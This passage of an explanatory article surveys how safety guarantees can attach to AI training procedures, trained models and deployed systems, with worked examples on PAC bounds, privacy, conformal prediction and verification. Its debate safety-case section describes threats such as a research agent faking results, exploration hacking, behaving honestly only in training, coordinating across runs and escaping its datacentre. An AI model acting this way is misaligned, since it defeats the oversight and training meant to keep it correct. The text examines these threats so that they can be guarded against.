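# Safety guarantees for AI: training procedures, trained models and deployed systems

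## What a safety guarantee says and what it can be about

A safety guarantee for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a claim, made with stated confidence and evidence, that a stated kind of harm will not exceed a stated level under stated conditions. Aviation, nuclear power, car making and medicine have used such claims for decades. Researchers and lawmakers now want comparable claims for systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

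Certifying a neural network raises a problem that certifying a bridge or a valve does not. Suppose an authority has certified a network that brakes a vehicle when somebody steps into the road, and the manufacturer then retrains it on new footage. The new network has the same design and purpose, but any of its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, may have changed. Whether it is still certified depends on what the authority certified: the training procedure, the particular network that resulted, or the vehicle on its route.

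### The parts of a guarantee

Software engineers ran into the question of what such a claim must contain well before machine learning became common. A committee of experts wrote the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), and concluded that the word "dependable" has "no useful meaning" for a system until somebody spells out what the system should bring about and in which environment. The committee wanted developers to state the properties they claim, their assumptions about the environment, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number. For AI the full list comes to six parts:

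- the object, meaning the thing that the claim covers
- the harm it rules out or limits
- the bound, meaning how much of that harm the claim allows
- the conditions under which the bound holds
- the confidence that the bound is correct
- the evidence for all this

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles, so long as it stays in the same operating domain. This claim has most of the six parts. The word "probably" stands for the confidence, which is only 63%, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Reaching the customary 95% requires either a bound about three times looser or about three million miles without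 a failure.

The conditions matter just as much. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the inference could fail if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, even though the cars themselves would not have changed. The National Research Council gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was dependable in that rocket. When engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, the assumptions about its environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. In engineering, a system's operational domain is the set of conditions for which its makers intend it and claim it is safe. These conditions should include time. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties its claims to a "deployment window", a fixed period after which evaluators have to reassess the system.

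Nobody can check a claim that leaves out any of the six parts. If the claim doesn't name a harm, no event counts against it. If it gives no bound, nobody can tell whether a single accident refutes it. If it doesn't state its conditions, the developer can always reply that the accident happened under conditions the claim didn't cover.

Even a mathematical proof of safety depends on assumptions. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee requires a specification of which effects are acceptable, a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification relative to that model. The result can be a proof for all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda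 by an international group of researchers, describes formal verification (mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a written specification) as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". The remaining doubt is about whether those assumptions hold. The agenda also concludes that, with the models and methods of 2025, these techniques could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time.

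### A standard that the system could fail

David Manheim took the point about missing parts further in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Verification means checking a thing against a requirement that it could fail. A metal rod, for example, is rated for a certain load, duration and temperature range, so a tester can load it and see whether it bends. Manheim argued that language models had no comparable standard stating what they must not do or where people should not use them. He held that until such a standard exists, testing a model for safety is meaningless, and that a model released without one is unsafe.

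The commenters mostly shared his worry but disputed his wording. One argued that a car with a given rod is surely as safe in a world without a safety standard for rods as in a world with one, even if using the rod without a standard is more foolish. Another observed that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, although there is no explicit standard for bears. A further objection concerned GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, which outside testers had tried and failed to make behave dangerously. Even without a written definition of dangerous behaviour, their failure is surely some evidence that such behaviour is hard to produce.

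Manheim granted that some things are safe and others unsafe regardless of what anyone knows about them. He then narrowed the claim in his title to say that if nobody can reasonably specify the ways in which a system could be unsafe, nobody can claim that it is safe in those ways. The objection about the rods doesn't refute this narrower claim. Whether a rod holds is a fact about the rod, but a guarantee is a commitment from one person to another, and a buyer can't hold a seller to it without a load figure. The failed attempts on GPT-4 are evidence, but somebody still has to write down the claim they support.

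A standard does not make anything safe by itself, of course. The commenter with the two rods added that a rod which meets its standard is fit for the car only if the standard is a reasonable one, and that "reasonable" is hard to define without falling back on common sense at some point. (Another commenter doubted that models are the right object at all and held that, exotic cases aside, only applications of a model can be unsafe.)

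### Four possible objects

A training procedure consists of the data, code, settings and random choices used to produce models. A developer can run it many times, and each training run yields a somewhat different model because the random choices differ. A trained model is the fixed set of weights that one run produced. A deployed system is a trained model together with its software, hardware, tools, safeguards, users and place of use.

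The smallest thing a safety guarantee can be about is a single output, such as an answer, a braking decision or a piece of code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions proofs that AI-written code meets a precise specification. Such a proof holds for that code even if the model that wrote it is unreliable.

The claims differ in what they generalise over. Let A be the procedure, r the random choices in one run, and A(r) the resulting model.

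- Procedure: the probability, over the random choices r, that A(r) is safe is at least 1 − δ. In words, most models this procedure yields are safe.
- Model: for one fixed model m and every input x in a set X, the output m(x) is acceptable. A weaker form allows a small share ε of bad outputs on inputs that arrive with known frequencies. In words, this model is safe on these inputs.
- System: for one system in one place, the expected number of harmful events per year is at most λ. In words, this system in this place causes harm at most this often.
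- Output: for one input x₀, the output y₀ is acceptable. Here there is nothing to generalise over.

A safety guarantee for a training procedure depends on a definition of what counts as a safe model. If the test for whether a model is safe is vague or mistaken, the guarantee has the same flaw.

### A shuttle bus with four guarantees

In an invented example, a company runs a shuttle bus through one town at no more than 18 km/h. A neural network uses camera images to brake for pedestrians, and a backup radar can apply the brakes on its own. The company ran the same training procedure twenty times, changing only the random choices, and all twenty models passed its acceptance test. It chose one of them for the bus.

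If twenty models trained by a procedure all pass a test, this supports a guarantee about the procedure: with 95% confidence, at least 86% of the models it produces will pass the same test. If the true share were lower, all twenty would pass less than one time in twenty. The guarantee also applies to models that have not been trained yet, but it allows for up to 14% of the procedure's models to fail the test.

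The company then tested the chosen model on 3,000 recorded street crossings from the town that it had not used to train or choose the model, and the model missed nobody. This shows with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in crossings of the kind recorded, but it gives no bound for the other nineteen models.

For the system, suppose that a pedestrian crosses close enough to require braking ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year, and that the radar, like the camera, misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and they fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Here that is at most one joint failure in a million crossings. The company could then guarantee that, on this route in daylight, the chance of the bus failing to brake for a pedestrian in a given year is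 below 1%. This guarantee depends almost entirely on the failures being independent. If heavy rain or a shared power supply disables both sensors together, they could in the worst case always fail at the same moments, and the bus could then fail to brake three or four times a year.

A guarantee for a single output is easier to get. At 18 km/h the bus travels 5 metres a second. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 5 × 0.4 + 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 7 metres to stop. If the radar measures 20 metres of clear road, the network's decision not to brake at that instant is safe, provided the reading is correct and nobody steps out from the side within those 7 metres.

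When the company retrains the network on new footage, the guarantee about the chosen model no longer applies to the bus, because the bus now runs different weights. The guarantee about the procedure covers the new model only if the company's definition of the procedure allows for added footage. The guarantee about the system still holds if the new network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, but someone has to show that again.

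The shuttle has a real counterpart in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator and is built around a network that detects pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for it. The operational domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The safety case identifies two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a person ("ghost braking"), which the driver has no chance to counteract. To limit these hazards, the safety case requires the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

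Engineers who had not helped develop the network then tested it on 208,884 unseen images. On its own, the detector had a false detection rate of 0.21%, above the permitted 0.1%. Borg and colleagues had added a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, which reduced the rate to 0.015%. It also raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the 7% limit. The same weights therefore met both limits only as part of a slightly larger component that included the second network.

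The test also counted some harmless outputs as errors. About half of the bare detector's false detections within 80 metres were children it had found but outlined too inaccurately. Braking for a child is the right response, as Borg and colleagues note, so an error by the model need not make the car behave dangerously.

SMIRK's radar also has a different role from the shuttle's. In SMIRK, the network runs only after the radar detects an object, and the car brakes only if both detect something. This reduces ghost braking, but the car misses a pedestrian if either one fails. On the shuttle, either device can trigger braking alone, so the shuttle misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for false alarms from both. A guarantee about ghost braking therefore gives no assurance about missed pedestrians, and vice versa.

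### Safety cases, certificates and two kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) insist that this argument must be about outcomes, so showing that a developer followed a design standard or tested with the best available techniques is not enough by itself. Their example for a large language model defines unacceptable risk as a probability of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It also includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and for a certain amount of further training. Once that margin is used up, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues use the example to sketch the form of a safety case and do not claim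 that such a case would be sound.

Certification is a formal statement by an authority or independent body that something meets set requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition under which a third party gives written assurance about "a product, process, or service", so a certificate can cover a way of working as well as a thing. A certified system can still hurt people if the requirements are poor. The paper adds that specifications, which used to cover only the code, must also cover the data and the learning process when a system uses machine learning.

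Evidence divides in a similar way. Process evidence shows how something was made, and includes records of where the data came from, reviews and logs of the training run. Product evidence comes from testing, analysing or operating the thing itself. For the shuttle, the training logs are process evidence and the 3,000 recorded crossings are product evidence. A safety case normally needs both, if only to show that the weights on the shuttle are the ones that were tested.

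The National Research Council considered evidence about a process a poor substitute for evidence about the product. Its committee wrote that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. In a factory, inspecting a sample of items from a production line gives evidence about the items nobody inspected. Software teams rarely build the same thing twice, so they seldom produce a comparable sample to inspect. A training procedure is different because it can be run repeatedly. The shuttle company ran its procedure twenty times and examined all twenty results, much as an inspector samples a production line.

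## Guarantees about a training procedure

The shuttle company learned about its training procedure by running it twenty times and testing all twenty models. Mathematicians can instead use learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from examples works. Before anyone trains a model, they can prove that, given enough training examples, the resulting model will err no more often than a certain limit.

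### What learning theory promises

The usual guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A training procedure picks a model that fits examples drawn at random from a fixed source, such as labelled street scenes from one town. Under a PAC guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, the model errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. The ε allows for rare cases that the model gets wrong, and the δ allows for an unlucky draw, such as street scenes that by chance all show dry weather.

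The simplest PAC guarantee covers a procedure that chooses from a finite set H of possible models and always returns one that makes no errors on its training examples. The proof is short:

1. Take one bad model, meaning one that errs on more than a share ε of all examples. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m training examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
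2. H contains at most |H| bad models, so the probability that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. If none of them does, every model that fits the training examples perfectly is a good one, including the model that the procedure returns.
4. Requiring |H| × e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Nothing in the proof depends on how the procedure searches through H. Any method that returns a perfect fit has the guarantee.

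There are 2^8,000,000 possible networks with one million weights stored in 8 bits each, so ln|H| is 8,000,000 × 0.693, or about 5.545 million. For an error of at most 1% (ε = 0.01) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), m must be at least (5,545,177 + 3) / 0.01, which is about 555 million examples. A network of a million weights is tiny by today's standards. If a developer instead trains the network and then tests it on about 300 fresh examples without an error, they can claim the same 1% with the same confidence, but only for that network.

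Almost all of the 555 million examples are needed because of the size of H. The 95% confidence level accounts for only 300 of them, and raising it to 99.9999% would add about 1,100.

Most real networks also make some errors on their training data. The weaker guarantee for these networks is that the true error exceeds the training error by at most √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m). Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1% for the same network would require nearly 28 billion examples. Neither guarantee holds if new examples come from a different source than the training data, and both treat all errors alike, so a missed pedestrian counts the same as an unnecessary stop.

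### Shorter descriptions and tighter bounds

The second step of the proof divides the allowance δ equally among all 2^8,000,000 networks, although training would hardly ever produce most of them. Dividing δ unevenly gives a tighter bound. Before seeing any data, the developer assigns each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of the bound in which ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the formula with the square root.

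If models with shorter descriptions get larger weights, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.693 times the number of bits in the compressed model. If the million-weight network makes no training errors and compresses from one megabyte to ten kilobytes, the 5.5 million in the earlier calculation falls to about 55,000, so 5.5 million training examples are enough. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models. The developer fixes one distribution before training and has another afterwards, and the bound is looser when the two are further apart.

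The tighter figure gives a weaker guarantee in one respect, because it can't be calculated before training. A developer can count the models in H in advance, but can measure a model's training error and compressed size only once it is trained. The tighter figure therefore applies to one particular model, although its 95% confidence still refers to the draw of the training examples.

For a long time, such bounds were vacuous for neural networks, meaning they allowed error rates of 100% or more. According to *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), a preprint, classical bounds computed over a network's weights become vacuous at about 100,000 weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first bounds below 100% for networks of practical size, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million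 labelled photographs, but described them as "far from tight". *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that a method from 2022 bounded the error of MobileViT, an image classifier, at 40.9% on ImageNet. The 2026 preprint claims certified error rates of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional image networks, about ten times their measured error of 0.8% to 1.0%.

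Language models added a difficulty because the words in a document are not independent examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, treated whole documents as the examples. Training sets contain too few documents for this approach to work except on drastically compressed models, which wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), by Lotfi and other colleagues, instead used single tokens (words or pieces of words) and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

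Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bounds and worked through a typical case, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight, and weights rounded to 3 bits. Their bound on the loss is about 3.8 nats per token, which is 1.8 above a training loss of around 2. A loss of x nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−x), so the training loss corresponds to a probability of 13.5% and the bound to about 2.2%. Blind guessing would give a probability of 1 in 50,000, a loss of nearly 11 nats. The bound is therefore much better than blind guessing, and on the open Pythia models it improved as the models grew. But it limits only errors in predicting the next token in contexts from the training text, so a model that satisfies it could still give dangerous advice.

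Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) come closer to a safety claim in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They certify safety judges, language models that read a prompt and a response and decide whether the response is safe. They start from an existing judge, such as Meta's Llama Guard, freeze its weights, and train only a small add-on. The frozen part does not depend on the certification examples, so only the add-on counts towards the description length. In the most compact setting for a judge with 8 billion weights, the add-on takes up 80 bits.

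On BeaverTails, a benchmark with about 300,000 labelled prompts and responses, the compact add-ons gave certified upper bounds on the error rate of between 16.9% and 22.6%, with 95% confidence. Add-ons made with LoRA, a standard method, take up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, or more than two bits per example, and their bound was 100%, which guarantees nothing. In testing, however, the judges with LoRA add-ons had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than those with compact add-ons.

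A safeguard that may be wrong in one case out of five should be used with other safeguards. The guarantee also holds only under narrow conditions. Lamb and colleagues assume that the supervised system keeps the same weights, standing instructions and mix of user prompts; a change in any of these requires a new calculation. They also assume that the frozen judge is independent of the certification examples, which is hard to confirm when the examples come from public benchmarks.

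### Properties that no single model has

Most formal proofs about machine learning concern trained networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes methods for training and data preparation as "critical but often neglected". But some guarantees, such as differential privacy, can only be about a procedure.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its records, and a patient worries that somebody could learn from the model that she was treated there. Let D be the data with her record and D′ the same data without it. A randomised training procedure A is differentially private with factor c if, for every such pair of data sets and every set S of possible models,

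P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ c × P(A(D′) ∈ S),

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. (Textbooks write c as e^ε, with an ε unrelated to the error rate above, and often allow a small extra probability of failure.) If c is close to 1, the procedure yields nearly the same spread of models with her record as without it. An outsider who begins with a 50% suspicion that the data include her can raise it to at most c/(1 + c). That is 52% for c = 1.1 and 73% for c = 2.7. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far any one record can move the weights in a training step and then adding random noise.

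This property belongs to the training procedure, not to any fixed set of weights. A procedure that ignores the records and always returns the same weights w is perfectly private. Another procedure might return w if the patient's record is in the data and different weights if it is not, which reveals whether her record was used. Both can produce exactly the same file, so somebody who has only the file cannot tell which procedure produced it. Testing a model can reveal that it has memorised a record, but to support the privacy guarantee an auditor needs the training code and evidence that the developer added the noise. The guarantee then covers anything that anyone later does with the weights, as long as they don't consult the records.

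Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error margins to a model's answers, is a less clear-cut case. For example, a model for skin conditions might return a list of possible diagnoses, and its developer wants the list to contain the right one 90% of the time. This share is called the coverage and is written 1 − α, so here α = 0.1. The developer takes n calibration cases that were not used in training and scores each by how badly the model did on the right diagnosis. The k-th smallest score becomes the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new patient, the list contains every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold.

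If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It is therefore at or below the threshold with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model returns long lists of possible diagnoses.

The probability is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Once the developer has drawn a set, the tool's coverage is fixed and can be above or below 90%. If no scores are tied, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

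| Calibration cases (n) | Rank of the threshold (k) | Distribution of coverage | Average coverage | Range for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | Beta(91, 10) | 90.1% | 83.6% to 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 88.1% to 91.8% |

The 90% guarantee describes the procedure's average coverage, and a particular tool's coverage can be lower. With 100 cases, about one calibration set in eighteen leaves the true coverage below 85%. A clinic can get a guarantee for its own tool by choosing a stricter threshold. With 1,000 cases, using the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives 95% confidence that the tool's coverage is at least 90%, but makes its lists somewhat longer.

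### Fifty models from one pipeline

A PAC guarantee doesn't limit how models differ on examples from outside the training source. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much models differ on such examples. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training.

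The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference, so a growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. But in the standard model of epidemics, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. The forecast that the fitting program returns can depend on where its search started.

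In their main image-recognition experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. They then stress-tested the models on altered images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Mean accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
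|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The models' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images had no clear correlation with scores on altered images, so they didn't help identify the more robust models. A larger classifier trained on far more data did better on every test, but the scores of 30 copies of it still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

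A second experiment tested ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage, and all were trained on photographs from four types of camera. On photographs from a fifth type, their results varied more than on the standard test, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain the increase (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth, so the standard test would not have warned a clinic that used the new camera.

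D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by misleading training data. Their example of the latter is a model for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Such a fault should appear in every model the procedure produces, so examining one may be enough to find it. With underspecification, the same procedure may produce both sound and faulty models.

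The same held for language. They pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times and then adapted each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the correlation between a model's gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

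These are small models from 2020, and the size of the spread may differ in current ones. The experiments also do not rule out guarantees about a training procedure. If all fifty classifiers had passed some stress test, the calculation used for the shuttle would show with 95% confidence that at least 94% of models produced by the procedure pass it. But someone has to think of the stress test first, and a developer can hardly repeat a frontier training run fifty times.

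### From debate training to honest answers

Measuring error rates also requires someone who knows the right answers, and there may be no such person when an AI system is more capable than its supervisors. Safety engineers are used to arguing from incomplete evidence. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes the ideal as a contract that holds for every permitted input, but concludes that in practice engineers can only infer that it holds from evidence about the system's design and performance. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, argue that such evidence requires understanding the whole process that produces and uses a learned component.

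*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) outlines an argument of this kind for a system slightly more capable than people. An AI company uses the system as a research agent, and the danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The system works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours at a time, does one or two weeks' worth of human work, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

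The company trains the agent through debate. One copy of the system, the prover, breaks its answer down into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. A model that imitates human judgement settles the final points, and the outcome determines the reward. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy for both sides. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, and has four premises:

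1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither side could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, at most a share ε′ of the system's answers are wrong.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps this share below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The equilibrium premise needs a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium, signs that training has stopped making progress, and a reason to think that it did not stop somewhere worse. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some successful strategies so that training does not reinforce them. To address this, Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. They list several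 ideas but write that nobody yet knows how to obtain such guarantees, which they call a major gap.

To get from equilibrium to correct answers, the sketch uses an imaginary procedure, M, which would be impractical to run because it would work through every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of reasoning to a judge. The sketch needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then grounds for believing that M's answers are mostly true. The first part fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find in a feasible amount of time. The second fails if human judges share a bias, since training would then reward the bias. In experiments so far, debate has improved judges' accuracy only when the debaters knew things that the judges did not.

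The other two premises concern deployment. A model that was honest in training may behave differently once its tasks change, or may have been honest only because it was in training. The company therefore keeps putting the agent's actions to debate and frequently retrains it with the same rewards. Because the weights keep changing, the guarantee doesn't apply to any fixed model, and a company that froze the weights would lose the support for the third premise.

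Whether occasional errors are tolerable depends on the setting. Since nobody can tell which errors will slip through, Buhl and colleagues assume that each does as much harm as possible. They then argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, more than the agent can commit before the reset. In a hypothetical example, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The agent then averages one bad action per run, but if the 0.1% is only an average over many runs, it could behave perfectly in nine runs and commit all ten bad actions in the tenth. The fourth premise therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, or evidence that the agent cannot concentrate them in one run. Buhl and colleagues also warn that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

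Both deployment premises fail where a single mistake could do great harm, because retraining would come too late. Even for the research agent, Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly, because they tend to justify a finished system and rarely follow hazards through its whole life, as established safety engineering does. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which includes retraining for as long as the system is in use. But of the three dangers the sketch names, it works out only research sabotage, and it leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre to similar arguments that are still unwritten.

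## Guarantees about one trained model

After training, a developer can examine the resulting model rather than consider every model the procedure might have produced. One objection is that a trained model is a program, and Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no algorithm can check the behaviour of every program.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, covers properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to "never prints a password" but not to "has fewer than 100 lines", which depends on the program's text.

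Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to alignment, the question of whether an AI system does what its makers intend. They suppose that somebody has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if it gives an acceptable output for every input. A universal checker, which could tell for any model whether it is aligned, would lead to a contradiction:

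1. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program P and input i, whether P ever stops when it runs on i.
2. For any P and i, a programmer can build a model M that responds to every question by first running P on i and then giving an answer that the judge accepts.
3. If P stops, M always gives an acceptable answer and is aligned. If P runs forever, M never answers and is not aligned.
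4. By checking M, the universal checker would therefore reveal whether P stops, which Turing proved that no algorithm can do in every case.

Melo and colleagues argue for building models that are aligned by design, not that safe AI is impossible. Developers would start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The simplest example is a filter that runs the judge on every output and substitutes a standard reply for any output the judge rejects. The model and filter together are then aligned, whatever the model's weights are. This works only if the model always stops and an acceptable standard reply exists for each input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a vehicle has no such neutral option, since both braking and not braking can hurt somebody. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

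A preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more pessimistic. It claims that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", meaning without certifying any unsafe system, without missing any safe one, and with a feasible amount of computation.

Neither paper rules out a proof about one particular model. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, including contrived ones like M. A network with fixed weights performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each input, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L of them, and a checker could in principle try each one. Melo and colleagues make this point, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes it for any fixed finite structure. He replies that a general AI needs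 a guarantee for every finite configuration it might become, and that no algorithm can decide such questions for all finite structures. That objection may matter for a system that rewrites itself, but it doesn't apply to a network with frozen weights, which is a single structure.

The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation, which can be enormous. A network with only five inputs of 32 bits each has 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Checking them all at a billion a second would take some 5 × 10^31 years. Gumbau Mezquita adds that for some specifications no shortcut exists, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. But this applies to the worst case. Checking the common type of neural network described below is also intractable in the worst case (the problem is NP-complete), yet solvers can still check many actual networks.

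### When the model runs in a loop

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and nothing in its weights forces it to stop, so developers limit the reply's length. An agent adds an outer loop in which the model calls a tool, receives the result as new input and continues until it signals that the task is finished. Melo and colleagues point out that this loop may never end, even though each step ends. If the agent can also store notes in files without limit, it can in principle carry out any computation, and the argument from Rice's theorem applies to it in full.

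A limit on steps and memory makes the question decidable again, and Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state. The computation needed to answer it then grows with the length of the task. An agent that takes 1,000 steps and receives 1,000 bits from its tools at each step has 2^1,000,000 possible histories.

Judging each output separately is also not enough for an agent. Reading a file of passwords and sending an email may each be acceptable, but emailing the passwords is not. Whether the agent can do this depends on its tools and permissions, which are not in the weights. A guarantee about the agent can therefore draw on a proof about the model, but it also has to cover those tools and permissions.

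Gumbau Mezquita's other main result is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying system whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The theorem doesn't rule out checking one finished version, so a developer who controls the modifications can instead keep each new version offline until somebody has checked it. But he warns that if the system can deploy its own changes, the new version may act before anyone has checked it.

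### Proving the compiler or checking its output

Because of Rice's theorem, designers of software verification tools have to give up one of three things, according to Urban and Miné. They can give up full automation and have an engineer help with the proof, give up generality and handle only some programs, or give up completeness and accept that the tool sometimes raises a false alarm or never finishes. Tools for neural networks give up at least generality, since they accept only certain kinds of network.

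Compilers illustrate the choice between a guarantee about a procedure and one about its result. A compiler translates the source code that people write into the binary code that a processor runs, and a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved their compiler correct. They used Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to show that the binary always behaves as the source code requires, provided that the source contains no operations that C leaves undefined. Urban and Miné describe the proof as a massive effort, but it only had to be done once, and it creates no extra work for avionics programmers who use CompCert.

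The alternative is translation validation. After each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the binary matches its source, so nobody has to prove the compiler correct. If the attempt fails, the engineers reject or investigate the binary, although it may be correct. Developers can make the compiler as complicated as they like and change it every day, but they have to check every binary it produces.

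A training procedure resembles a compiler, and a trained model resembles a binary. Proving that a procedure yields only safe models would be like proving a compiler correct, as was done for CompCert. Verifying one trained network is like checking that one binary matches its source code. The analogy is imperfect because source code defines exactly what the binary should do, while training data gives the right answers only for the examples it contains. Anyone verifying a trained network therefore has to write a separate specification, and the proof covers only the properties in that specification.

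### A proof for a network with two neurons

Most verification tools work on networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose that a tiny network helps to keep the shuttle bus in its lane. Its input x is the distance in metres that the bus has drifted to the right, with negative numbers for drift to the left. Its output y is a steering correction to the left, in degrees. The network has two neurons, a and b:

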